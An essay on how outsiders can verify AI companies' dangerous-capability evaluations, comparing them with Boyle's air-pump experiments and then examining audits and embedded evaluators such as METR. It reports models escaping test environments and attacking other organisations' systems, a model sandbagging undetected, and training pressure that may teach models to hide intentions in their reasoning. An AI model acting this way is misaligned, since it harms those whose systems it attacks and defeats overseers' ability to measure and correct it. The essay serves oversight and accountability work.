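# How outsiders can come to trust AI companies' claims about dangerous capabilities

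## What the companies claim and why outsiders cannot check it

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computers, or doing the work of AI researchers. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others run many of these evaluations themselves, often on models they have not yet released, and publish summaries of the results. Officials, customers, journalists and scientists rely on the summaries to judge how dangerous the models are. Nearly all of these readers are outsiders who do not ordinarily have access to a company's models, data or staff, so they cannot repeat the tests or look at the raw records.

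In an August 2026 editorial in *Science*, *Who checks what AI can do?*, the computer-security researcher Thorsten Holz wrote that the most important findings about advanced AI are also the hardest to verify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credited the companies for reporting this, but added that outside them there was "no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened". Because scientists of every discipline read *Science*, the editorial's publication there means that the complaint has spread beyond specialists in AI safety, though one editorial cannot show how widely scientists share it.

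### From a test to a decision

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from AI, describe the usual evaluation procedure in *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). Evaluators first list the ways a model could cause harm. They then design proxy tasks, which are safer or smaller stand-ins for harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it succeeds, the company takes some action, such as holding back the release.

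In a simple hacking test, evaluators give the model a copy of a program with a known flaw and ask for an exploit, an input that makes the program run an attacker's commands. They give the model a fixed amount of time and certain tools, run whatever it produces on an isolated machine, and record whether the attack worked. They repeat this with many programs to get a score. The score depends on both the model and elicitation, the effort evaluators put into bringing out the model's full ability with prompts, tools, extra training and computing time.

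The company reports such scores in a system card, the document it publishes with a model. It compares them with a threshold, a level of capability at which it has said it will add safeguards or stop. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is typical. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of a known kind, and CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. On two long virology tasks Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had marked as notable. It also beat the 90th percentile of 57 human specialists at predicting how RNA sequences would perform. But when experts tried to plan attacks with its help, the biologists' median rating of its usefulness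 was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and one chemist gave it 0.

Anthropic concluded that the model may cross CB-1 but does not cross CB-2. It kept the filters and access controls that go with CB-1. As a precaution, it also kept some further limits on biological research that it had introduced for an earlier model.

Anthropic calls its automated tests necessary but not sufficient, and it based that CB-2 verdict on weaknesses reviewers had noticed rather than on a score. The model had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misreported the literature and gave overconfident estimates. OpenAI also leaves room for judgement. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, points out that under OpenAI's framework test results inform a threshold decision that rests on all the available evidence. That is reasonable when the tests are crude, but it makes the decision hard to challenge.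 The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its November model fell short of CB-2, but still asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. When Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 in June, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

A risk report is a broader document in which a company argues that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers all the company's models, including those it runs only internally, as well as its safeguards and security. It concludes with a rating for each danger. For example, it rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones as low "but with substantial uncertainty." The August *Risk Report* (2026) presents part of the argument as numbered claims, each of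 which a reader can in principle dispute.

### Can, cannot, and low risk

These documents mix claims that a model can do something, claims that it cannot, and claims that the risk is low. These three kinds of claim need very different evidence.

A single success can prove that a model can do something, provided that someone competent sees it and the model did not remember the answer from its training data. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said only that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level. A model at that level can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the demonstrations the company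 had by 1 September. Astra had a perfect score on an existing test of exploit writing. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, staff built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate exercise led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level.

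People who watch such an attack run can dispute little except whether a few successes count as the "many" systems in the definition. The public did not see the attack, because OpenAI was still reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers and had good reason to keep it secret. This obstacle is temporary, since once the flaws are fixed, the company can publish the exploit and anyone can try it on the old version.

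Nothing comparable exists for the statement that a model cannot do something. Suppose that evaluators let a model attempt a task 50 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. To find the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.058, or about 6%.

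Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* attempts without a success, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*, which is 6% for the 50 attempts here. An attacker with a 6% chance at each try has about an even chance of at least one success in twelve tries. The evaluators would need about 300 straight failures to lower the limit to 1%. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight attempts under each set of conditions on its automated biological design tasks. Those tasks have graded scores, so the rule does not apply to them directly, but eight straight failures on a pass-or-fail task would still be consistent with a success rate as high as 31%.

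Even this limit holds only for further attempts made in the same way, with the same prompts, tools and time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an early example. In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Repeating the original test would have made the 5% figure more precise but would not have shown that the model could reach 71%. Such changes still matter with the models of 2026. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure of the RNA task when Anthropic gave it more time and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. A model may also hold back, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do so undetected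 when testers pushed it to.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. They say that failure gives no strong evidence of inability, but I think it can when it follows long and skilled effort. They allow an exception for misuse. If the evaluators are better than any likely attacker at drawing out the model's abilities, perhaps because only they have a version without safeguards, the attacker will probably fail where they did. This supports only the narrower claim that people less able and less well equipped than the testers cannot get the model to do something, and the strength of that claim depends on how hard the testers tried. Anthropic says in the Mythos 5.1 card that getting the most scientific help out of a model remains "challenging and error-prone" even for experienced researchers.

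A model with dangerous abilities can still pose a low risk, because risk also depends on the safeguards, the number and skill of likely attackers, and the model's behaviour. A claim that risk is low can therefore be wrong in more ways than a claim about the model's abilities. Anthropic's February verdicts assumed that its filters against requests for help with biological weapons were working. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that those filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and that Anthropic had downgraded its verdict. Even a well-run capability test would not have revealed this. The company also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low" after the escapes from test environments.

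### Five things to believe

An outsider who reads that a model falls short of a threshold, and accepts it, has accepted five things.

1. *The company ran the test as it describes.* The number of attempts, the time limits, the tools and the scoring all come from the company's account. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house.

2. *It ran the test on the model it names.* A model exists in many versions, saved at different points in training and with or without safeguards. The experts who probed Mythos 5.1 for help with weapons generally used an earlier version from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards. The company suspects that the weaknesses it counted against CB-2 are somewhat worse in that version than in the final one. What the public can use is different again: in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company offers everyone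 a guarded version, Fable, and reserves Mythos for organisations it has vetted. Some models are out of reach altogether, such as the "Model 2" of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), which is more capable than Mythos 5.

3. *The test measures what the company says it measures.* One of Anthropic's tests has the model design pieces of DNA that slip past the screening of firms that make DNA to order. Anthropic now doubts that a high score means a working virus, since the grading can pass designs that would fail in the laboratory and reject some that might succeed. It plans to drop the test.

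4. *The conclusion follows from the result.* The reviewers' finding that Mythos 5.1 rarely had new ideas, which comes partly from an exercise of 16 hours, has to support a statement about what a well-funded team could do with the model over a whole weapons programme. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its original review that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

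5. *The company left out nothing that matters.* Anthropic at first reported three incidents in which its models had got out of tests, after a review of 141,006 runs. On 2 September the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, sent a letter asking whether the company could now affirm that there were no others. Eight days later Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reported that a much larger search had turned up four. Only the company could have made that search, and only the company knows how it was done.

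If the document is detailed enough, a careful reader can partly judge whether a company's tests measure the right things and support its conclusions. Barnett and Thiergart would require companies to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests so that outside experts can review them. These assumptions are that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant threats, that the proxy tasks are good stand-ins, and that the elicitation was adequate. Such a review would expose weak reasoning, but it would do much less to show that a test took place as described, that the model was the one named, or that the company mentioned every bad result. Those are facts about what happened inside the company, and an invented or incomplete account of them can still be well reasoned.

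### Why the companies withhold evidence

In its February 2026 report on sabotage risk, Anthropic says it redacted text where publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Preventing theft and protecting privacy are also reasons to redact, and all four reasons are serious.

In biology and hacking, the evidence of a dangerous ability is often dangerous itself. A transcript in which a model solves a hard step towards a weapon gives every reader the solution, and the prompts show them how to get it again. Once the text is public, nobody can take it back. The risk of malicious readers is real. Anthropic says it blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons work, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological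 weapons* (2026). Governments have acted on the same reasoning before. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts how, after the Second World War, the US Atomic Energy Act made whole categories of nuclear knowledge "born secret", and officials released them only after review. Publication can also spoil a test, because later models may learn the answers in training. Anthropic trusts its RNA results partly because the firm that supplied the sequences has never published them.

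The main theft risk is to the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's filters and train it further for harmful work, and each outsider given deep access adds another way they could leak. Barnett and Thiergart, who are critical of the companies' safety claims, think some tests are meaningful only if the weights are secure. Evaluators have an advantage in those tests because they can use the model without its safeguards, and a thief could do the same. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart also cited experts who thought a determined state could already steal the weights of leading models.

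Commercial secrecy can also benefit the public. In September Anthropic wrote that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its research. It based this conclusion partly on internal measures, many of which it redacted as sensitive. Publishing details of what speeds up AI research would help rivals, some of which may be less careful than the company that publishes. Privacy is another reason to withhold evidence. Data from real use consists of conversations, code and documents that belong to customers and contractors, who have no say in whether it is published, and removing names does not always hide who wrote them.

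Withholding information can serve a company's own interests, most plainly when the reason is commercial secrecy. Guarding the model weights protects the company's most valuable property as well as the public, and protecting privacy helps keep customers. Withholding details to prevent misuse can also be convenient, because an account of a failed safeguard may be both risky to publish and embarrassing, and readers can't tell which reason led the company to remove it. In the contents list of Anthropic's February risk report, even the title of one appendix is missing. Showing the redacted text to someone else helps. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) gave all the redacted passages to METR and to an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. The public then has to rely on the reviewers, who may themselves be restricted. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026)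 of METR disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto or redact their text, though it redacted nothing.

### Trusting and checking

In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes of its progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Someone who takes a statement on faith relies on the speaker's record, competence and motives, whereas checking it means having reasons to believe it that don't depend on who made it.

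Candour is a good reason for trust. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he was sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports at first, but the 186-page August report raised his opinion of the company because it disclosed mistakes that it could have kept quiet. This was on the condition that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders cannot check that condition from the disclosures alone, because a company that admits nine faults and hides a tenth looks the same to them as one that had only nine.

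An honest company can also be wrong. Anthropic may have believed what it wrote in February about its filters against biological weapons, and a reader who trusted it completely would have shared its mistake. Someone able to inspect the contractors' traffic could have found that the filters were off.

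## How experiments became believable in Boyle's England

Long before there were AI companies, people had to decide whether to believe tests they had not seen. In *New Experiments Physicomechanical, Touching the Air* (1660), Robert Boyle reported that when he pumped the air out of a glass vessel, candles went out, animals died, and the mercury in a barometer sank. Hardly anyone else in Europe had a machine that could do this, yet his reports came to count as facts. *Pump and Circumstance*, by the historian of science Steven Shapin (1984), examines how this happened, concentrating on Boyle's writing. *Leviathan and the Air-Pump*, by Shapin and Simon Schaffer (1985), adds the story of Boyle's opponents, chiefly the philosopher Thomas Hobbes.

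Until about that time, philosophers had kept the word "knowledge" for what they could prove, as in geometry, and called the rest opinion. Boyle and his colleagues gave up on such certainty about causes. They compared nature to a clock, whose hands anyone can read although different mechanisms could be driving them. But they could be sure of the "matter of fact", meaning what had happened in an experiment.

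According to Shapin, an event that only one man had seen did not yet count as a matter of fact. Boyle compared this to the courts, where one witness could not convict a man of murder but two ordinarily could. Thomas Sprat, the first historian of the Royal Society, made the same comparison, writing that people who accepted two or three witnesses in matters of life and property could hardly complain when the Society offered sixty or a hundred.

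Shapin and Schaffer describe three "technologies" that Boyle used to win agreement: the machine, the written report, and the rules for how experimenters dealt with one another. They use the word for all three because they see each as a tool for producing knowledge.

### The machine

The instrument maker Ralph Greatorex and, above all, Boyle's assistant Robert Hooke built the pump in 1658 and 1659. Shapin and Schaffer's chapter *Seeing and Believing* describes how it worked. A glass globe of about 30 quarts, the receiver, sat on top of a brass cylinder 14 inches long and 3 inches wide. A piston with a leather top moved up and down inside the cylinder. The operator closed the tap between the globe and the cylinder and wound the piston to the top. He then drew it down and opened the tap, so that some of the air in the globe spread into the cylinder. He closed the tap again, took out a small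 valve, and pushed the piston up to drive that air outside.

Each round took more effort than the last. With these dimensions, each stroke removes about a twentieth of the remaining air, so even a perfectly tight pump would need at least 80 strokes to remove 99% of the air. Boyle's pump was never perfectly tight, even though he sealed it with pitch, rosin, wood ash and salad oil, and mended cracks in the glass with a paste of quicklime and cheese scrapings. His results depended on other people agreeing that the pump was tight enough.

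Boyle put a barometer inside the receiver of his air pump, a trial he called the main benefit he had hoped for from the machine. If the pressure of the surrounding air holds up the mercury in the tube, the mercury should sink as the pump removes that air. It sank in stages, and with a later, tighter pump it fell exactly to the level of the mercury in the basin.

Few people could check Boyle's air-pump experiments for themselves. Shapin estimates that a pump cost at least £25, more than Hooke later earned in a year as the Royal Society's curator. Shapin could trace only six or seven pumps from the years after the invention, and two of those are uncertain.

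### More witnesses

The simplest way to get more witnesses was to put more people in the room. Members of the Royal Society, which met at Gresham College in London from 1660, watched the pump at work in their ordinary meeting rooms. Hooke drew up a procedure for some of those present to sign the record of each experiment. Boyle named the mathematicians John Wallis, Seth Ward and Christopher Wren as witnesses to the barometer trial.

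These men could judge what they saw, but everyone outside the room still had to decide whether to believe them. Boyle wrote that a good witness must know the subject and report it honestly. His contemporaries judged both qualities largely by social standing, so they trusted an Oxford professor's word more than a peasant's.

Someone who repeats an experiment doesn't have to take anyone's word for the result. Boyle wrote his book as a letter to his nephew, and explained in the preface that he gave so much detail partly so that his nephew could repeat the trials without mistakes. Almost nobody repeated them. When Boyle prepared a sequel seven years after the first trials, he said he had heard of only one or two other engines that worked, and one or two new experiments made with them. By 1680 he expected that many of his experiments would never be repeated, even by him. He had foreseen the reasons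 in 1660. The trials took great care and a lot of time, and anyone repeating them had to pay for the engine and for a man to run it.

For readers who would never see a pump, Boyle tried to describe each trial so fully that they could picture it and judge it as if they had been there. Shapin calls this virtual witnessing. Boyle hoped they would treat his accounts as "standing Records" and build on them without repeating the trials. He paid for detailed engravings of his actual machine, with shadows and cut-away parts, although a simple diagram would have been cheaper. One engraving shows a dead mouse in the receiver. He also left a visible gap on the page between his account of what happened and his interpretation of it, so that people could read the account alone.

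Boyle also reported failures. Two flat, polished marbles stick together in the open air, and he thought air pressure held them. They should therefore have separated in the empty receiver, but they did not. He published the result anyway and blamed a leak. According to Shapin, this kind of candour served to reassure beginners whose own trials went wrong and to suggest to everyone else that the author was not hiding inconvenient results.

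Any number of readers can be virtual witnesses, but they see only what the author has chosen to write. Shapin points out that no report can mention every circumstance that might affect an experiment. A factual style also doesn't prove that the experiment happened. Boyle suspected that the French mathematician Blaise Pascal had never done some of the underwater experiments he described, even though Pascal wrote about them as matters of fact.

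### How to disagree

Boyle's social rules governed how experimenters disagreed. They should criticise a man's findings but not his character, because an insulted opponent would never become a colleague. They should speak confidently about facts and doubtfully about causes, and admit their mistakes. Anyone who brought a new experimental fact was welcome, including alchemists if they left out their obscure theories. Boyle praised the diligence of the Jesuit Franciscus Linus, who rejected his explanations but accepted his experiments and tried some of his own.

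The pump also helped keep disputes civil, because an experimenter who disbelieved a result could blame the equipment instead of calling its owner a liar.

These rules protected facts from quarrels about theory, but somebody had to decide which claims were facts and which were theory. Boyle's main idea was that air has a "spring", meaning it pushes back when squeezed and expands when released. He sometimes called this a hypothesis, but Shapin observes that Boyle treated it like a fact by declaring it proved by experiment and refusing to discuss its cause.

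### The water that would not fall

The Dutch natural philosopher Christiaan Huygens made the only sustained attempt of the 1660s to repeat Boyle's work with an independently built pump. Shapin and Schaffer reconstruct it from his notebooks and letters. Huygens watched Boyle's pump in London in the spring of 1661 and built his own in Holland that autumn, with a modified valve and seals. To test it, he stood a tube of water in the receiver, arranged like a barometer. As he pumped, the water fell to the level of the basin, as expected. When he let the air back in, the water rose again, but a bubble slightly larger than a hemp seed remained at the top.

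Huygens wondered whether this air had come out of the water. In December he left water in the emptied receiver for many hours to draw out its air, then repeated the trial. This time the water did not fall, however much he pumped, an effect historians call anomalous suspension. When he let a small bubble into the tube, it grew with each stroke of the pump until it had pushed the water down into the basin.

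Huygens took the suspended water as proof that his pump was better than Boyle's, and thought some fluid finer than air was holding it up. Boyle thought the water stayed up because Huygens had left too much air in the receiver, and recommended a gauge to measure how much. Huygens replied that he had done the experiment more than thirty times. Boyle and Hooke answered that they did not question his reasoning, "but only the stanchness of his pump". Each side was now using the result to judge the pump and the pump to judge the result. The sociologist Harry Collins later found the same circular reasoning in modern laboratories.

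Nobody in England could settle the matter, because nobody there could produce the effect. The Royal Society's pump leaked and was often in pieces. One member, Robert Moray, suggested that English water might differ from Dutch water. The pump worked better after Hooke took charge of it in November 1662, but he still could not get the air out of the water.

Huygens came to London in June 1663. On 1 July he and Hooke tried the experiment and failed. About a week later Hooke succeeded, and so did a group of other members of the Society, who needed at least two days to draw the bubbles out of the water. Huygens also recorded that the experiment worked two or three times with a seven-foot tube in front of Boyle and the Society's president, Lord Brouncker.

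Boyle still suspected leftover air. That autumn he and Brouncker removed the air from some mercury and tested it in the open, without a pump. The mercury stood at least 52 inches high, although ordinary air pressure supports only about 30. After this both sides accepted that the effect was real and no longer treated it as evidence against anyone's pump. To explain it today, a physicist would consider the attraction between liquid and glass, surface tension, viscosity and any remaining air.

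For about eighteen months, Boyle's side doubted a real effect, largely because its equipment was not good enough to show it. Boyle had written that a faithful reporter should not conceal his failures, but he never published an account of this episode. When he complained in his sequel that hardly anyone had used such engines, he left out Huygens's finding, and Shapin remarks that Boyle "was not being entirely straightforward".

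Shapin and Schaffer also traced how the pumps spread, and they found nobody in that decade who had built a version of Boyle's machine from the book alone. Huygens had seen one in London, and a group in Paris needed his help to build theirs. Otto von Guericke in Germany and the Accademia del Cimento in Florence had full descriptions but did not build one. This evidence is limited, because the Florentines were content with their barometer tubes and never tried to copy the pump.

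Air pumps became common only in the 1670s. Denis Papin, who had worked with Huygens, published a simpler design, and Paris craftsmen began to sell pumps ready-made. By 1678 a Paris pump cost the equivalent of four guineas, and disputes about whether pumps worked had largely died down.

### Hobbes's objections and Boyle's reply

Hobbes attacked the whole enterprise in August 1661 in *Dialogus physicus*, a dialogue in which he questions an experimenter. He starts with access to the experiments, because if facts depend on witnesses, people must be free to come and witness. The experimenter says that about fifty men meet at Gresham College. Hobbes asks whether anyone who wishes may come and give an opinion, and the experimenter admits that the place is not public. Hobbes replies that it must then have a master, who could turn the fifty into a hundred if he pleased. The Society presented the witnesses'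 agreement as general, even though somebody had decided who could be a witness.

He would still have objected if the meetings had been open to everyone. Unless all the members saw an effect at the same moment, he argued, some of them would be relying on testimony, as readers of history do.

Hobbes also denied that seeing an effect tells anyone its cause. He thought philosophy meant reasoning from causes to effects or from effects back to causes, and collecting curious sights did neither. In his view, one experiment was enough if reasoning could find the cause, and Boyle's forty-three were no help if it couldn't. He rejected the idea that experimenters could record the bare facts and leave causes for later. Anyone who says the pump has emptied the receiver is already relying on a theory of how the pump works, and that theory may be wrong.

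Hobbes offered a different explanation. He thought part of the air was so fine that it would slip past any piston. On this view, the pump never removes the air and only stirs up a violent wind in the receiver, which kills the animals and blows out the candles.

Boyle replied in 1662 and again in *Animadversions upon Mr. Hobbes' Problemata de Vacuo* (1674). He said about the room that he had given the Society his pump so that its members could repeat his experiments and need not take them on trust, and that Hobbes's own patron, the Earl of Devonshire, was a member. This shows that the members were not credulous, but it does not answer the complaint that they chose one another. In December 1660 the Society had capped its membership at 55, not counting barons and men of higher rank, though it soon raised the cap.

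Boyle conceded a good deal about causes. He said his business was to show that the air has a spring, whatever might produce it, and he pointed out that Hobbes had not denied any of the facts he reported. To deal with the leaks, he put the cylinder of his new pump under water and asked how air could get past a submerged piston. To look for a finer fluid, he worked a bellows inside the emptied receiver and aimed it at a feather, which did not move. He concluded that people could go on believing in such a fluid but could not use it to explain what the pump did.

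Boyle's best answer to Hobbes was to repeat the marble experiment successfully. Hobbes had taken Boyle's earlier failure to separate the marbles as proof that the receiver was never empty, and the experimenter in Hobbes's dialogue says that nobody could have doubted Boyle's explanation if they had separated. Boyle announced in 1669 that he had separated them. In 1674 he described how easily they separated once he had emptied the receiver well, and complained that Hobbes had not added any new experiments of his own.

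Hobbes was right that air would get into the pump around the piston, past the leather, and when the brass bent under the strain. Boyle, Huygens and the Society spent the next few years trying to fix such faults, and did not let Hobbes take part. But Hobbes gave people who disagreed with him no way to find out who was right except by following his reasoning, whereas Boyle's method let them improve the machine and try again.

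### A gentleman's word

In *A Social History of Truth* (1994), Shapin returned to the question of whom people believed. Wintroub (2019) sets out the argument in *The pharmakon of 'If'*. A gentleman had money and education and depended on nobody, so others assumed he was free to tell the truth. Doubting his word in public meant calling him a liar, one of the worst insults there was. Gentlemen had therefore developed polite ways to disagree, and Boyle's circle adopted them for science. Women and poor people were considered unreliable witnesses because they depended on others. Even the assistants who helped Boyle with his experiments barely appear in the record, and Shapin calls them "invisible technicians".

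The book won wide praise but set off a furious exchange in the journal *Isis*, where critics accused Shapin of breaking the rules of the historian's craft. More recently, others have blamed such work for undermining truth by suggesting that each society has its own truth. Wintroub replies that these critics confuse describing a development with causing it.

His own objection is that gentlemanly status was too easy to fake for a gentleman's word to be a reliable basis for facts. Books of manners taught readers how to pass for gentlemen, and some also recommended a little deceit. Boyle's own father was a robber baron with invented noble ancestors.

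The 1985 book has its critics too. In a journal review headed *Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer, Leviathan and the Air-Pump*, the reviewer thought some of its claims over-enthusiastic and allowed that readers might doubt how far its analogy between politics and science holds. The reviewer still recommended that every historian of science read its account of the trouble people had repeating Boyle's experiments. Other historians have asked whether one English society set the pattern for later science.

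Shapin and Schaffer end with the words "Hobbes was right", meaning that people make knowledge just as they make governments. The suspended water supports only part of this claim. People decided how to test the water and whose pump to trust, but whether it fell was not up to them. In July 1663 Hooke watched it stay up, though he remained confident that more pumping would have brought it down.

### What a company laboratory can borrow

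An AI company could use several of Boyle's methods with little change. It can invite qualified people to watch a test, publish their names and have them sign the record. It can describe the test so that readers can picture it, report what went wrong, and separate what the model did from what the company concludes. But the methods would have the same weaknesses as before. The company controls the site, chooses who enters, and can leave out the result that troubles it most, as Boyle did with the suspended water.

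That episode is also a warning about claims that a model cannot do something. Hooke and his colleagues were skilled and looked for the effect repeatedly, but they missed it until they had a tighter pump and help from the man who had found it. Evaluators who fail to draw a dangerous ability out of a model may likewise need better tools or help to find it.

The old reasons for trusting a gentleman do not apply well to a company. Boyle's wealth did not depend on the results of his air-pump experiments, while a company that finds its model too dangerous may have to delay selling it. In any case, modern institutions rely less on personal standing than on numbers, standard forms and auditors. The accounting scholar Michael Power has described the spread of auditing.

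Boyle also wanted other people to have his machine. He published a picture of it, gave the original to the Royal Society in May 1661, and hoped that cleverer men would improve on it. His subject was the air, which is the same everywhere, so Huygens in Holland and the Florentines with their tubes could investigate it without his permission. An outsider who wants to test a claim about an unreleased model, however, needs that very model. Some companies publish their models' weights, but others keep them from rivals and thieves. Few people in Boyle's day had the money and skill to copy a pump, whereas anyone who can reach a model's weights can easily copy them, and the company's security is meant to prevent that.

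## Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

AI companies have begun to show outsiders unreleased models, internal documents or private data, and to let them publish some of their conclusions. Robert Boyle did something similar when he invited professors to watch his air pump experiments and named them in print. Outside access gives the public someone other than the company to believe, but how much this helps depends on what the outsiders could see and how much of it they are allowed to disclose.

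### Audit, review and investigation

In an *audit*, an outside party uses non-public information to check a company's claims or practices against a stated standard. The standard might be a law, an industry norm or the company's own safety policy. An auditor who can see the records of a dangerous-capability evaluation can confirm that the company ran it as described and on the model it named. But a test run as described can still be a poor one, and an audit does not show that the test measures what the company says it measures unless the standard covers test quality.

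In a *review of a company's argument*, outsiders read a document the company has written, often a fuller private version. They judge whether the tests measure the right things and whether the conclusion follows from the results. They mostly accept the company's account of what its staff did and found.

In an *independent investigation*, outsiders choose the question and gather evidence themselves. The evaluation nonprofit METR has also worked this way, as one of the organisations that investigated when runaway OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's staff read thousands of logs and used company laptops, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). With enough time and access, investigators can address all five things an outsider has to believe, but they usually still have to trust the company to give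 them the right model.

Auditors find it hardest to establish that the company left out nothing that matters. An auditor can confirm that every record in a file is genuine without learning that a second file exists. Auditors have a better chance of finding omissions if they can search the company's systems without asking permission and talk to employees whom managers did not choose.

### Four levels of assurance

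A questionnaire and a year of unrestricted inspection could both be called audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell them apart.

At AAL-1, auditors examine particular AI systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and examine the whole company as well as individual models. AAL-3 and AAL-4 move towards continuous checking. At AAL-4, the result should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. Rival states would want this kind of assurance before relying on a treaty.

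Brundage and colleagues rated the best practice at the time as AAL-1. They wanted the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, and thought the top levels would need methods that were not yet ready.

A more recent evaluation still fits their description of AAL-1. On 1 September, METR (2026) published an assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR's staff also ran a few tests of their own over ten business days, with access to the model's visible reasoning. They drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

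### The companies' case for confidential access

AI companies argue that confidential access gives the public the benefit of scrutiny without the dangers of publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made this case in its 2025 report on third-party assessments. The Forum argues that outside experts can confirm a company's findings or supply skills it lacks, but that every extra person with access to sensitive material is a security risk. It therefore wants access tailored to the purpose of each assessment.

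Anthropic made a fuller argument on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, again because of misuse and commercial secrecy. It would therefore show the evidence to evaluators, who would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with everyone else. It said the aim was for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does.

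In the same post, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members are embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company much as its own employees do. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic doesn't pay METR. According to IT之家, METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees and is funded by individuals, charities and government bodies.

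Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms for publication. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions in public and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

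Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The daily access is similar, but bank examiners have legal authority, while METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to it. Critics quoted by IT之家 cited conflicts of interest and the auditing industry's record, and wanted stronger government regulation. At the time, OpenAI had not announced a comparable plan, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had praised the idea.

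### METR reads Anthropic's arguments

By then, METR had been examining Anthropic's claims for more than a year, starting with a pilot report that Anthropic wrote in the summer of 2025. In it, the company argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes of its own accord and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the evaluators tested that argument.

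On 20 August 2025 a small METR team received an unredacted draft, along with a critical review by an internal Anthropic team. METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its judgement would rest on. It asked the company to confirm, for example, that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability, that the company had never seen the model deliberately do badly in a test, and that METR's access was good enough to get results close to the best that Anthropic's staff had seen.

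One of Anthropic's answers turned out to be doubtful. Opus 4 works through problems in a written "chain of thought", which evaluators read for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards or punishes what the model writes there, the model may learn to hide those signs. Anthropic first said that the amount of such training was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. No outsider reading the public version could have started that inquiry, and Anthropic's own authors apparently had not known the answer.

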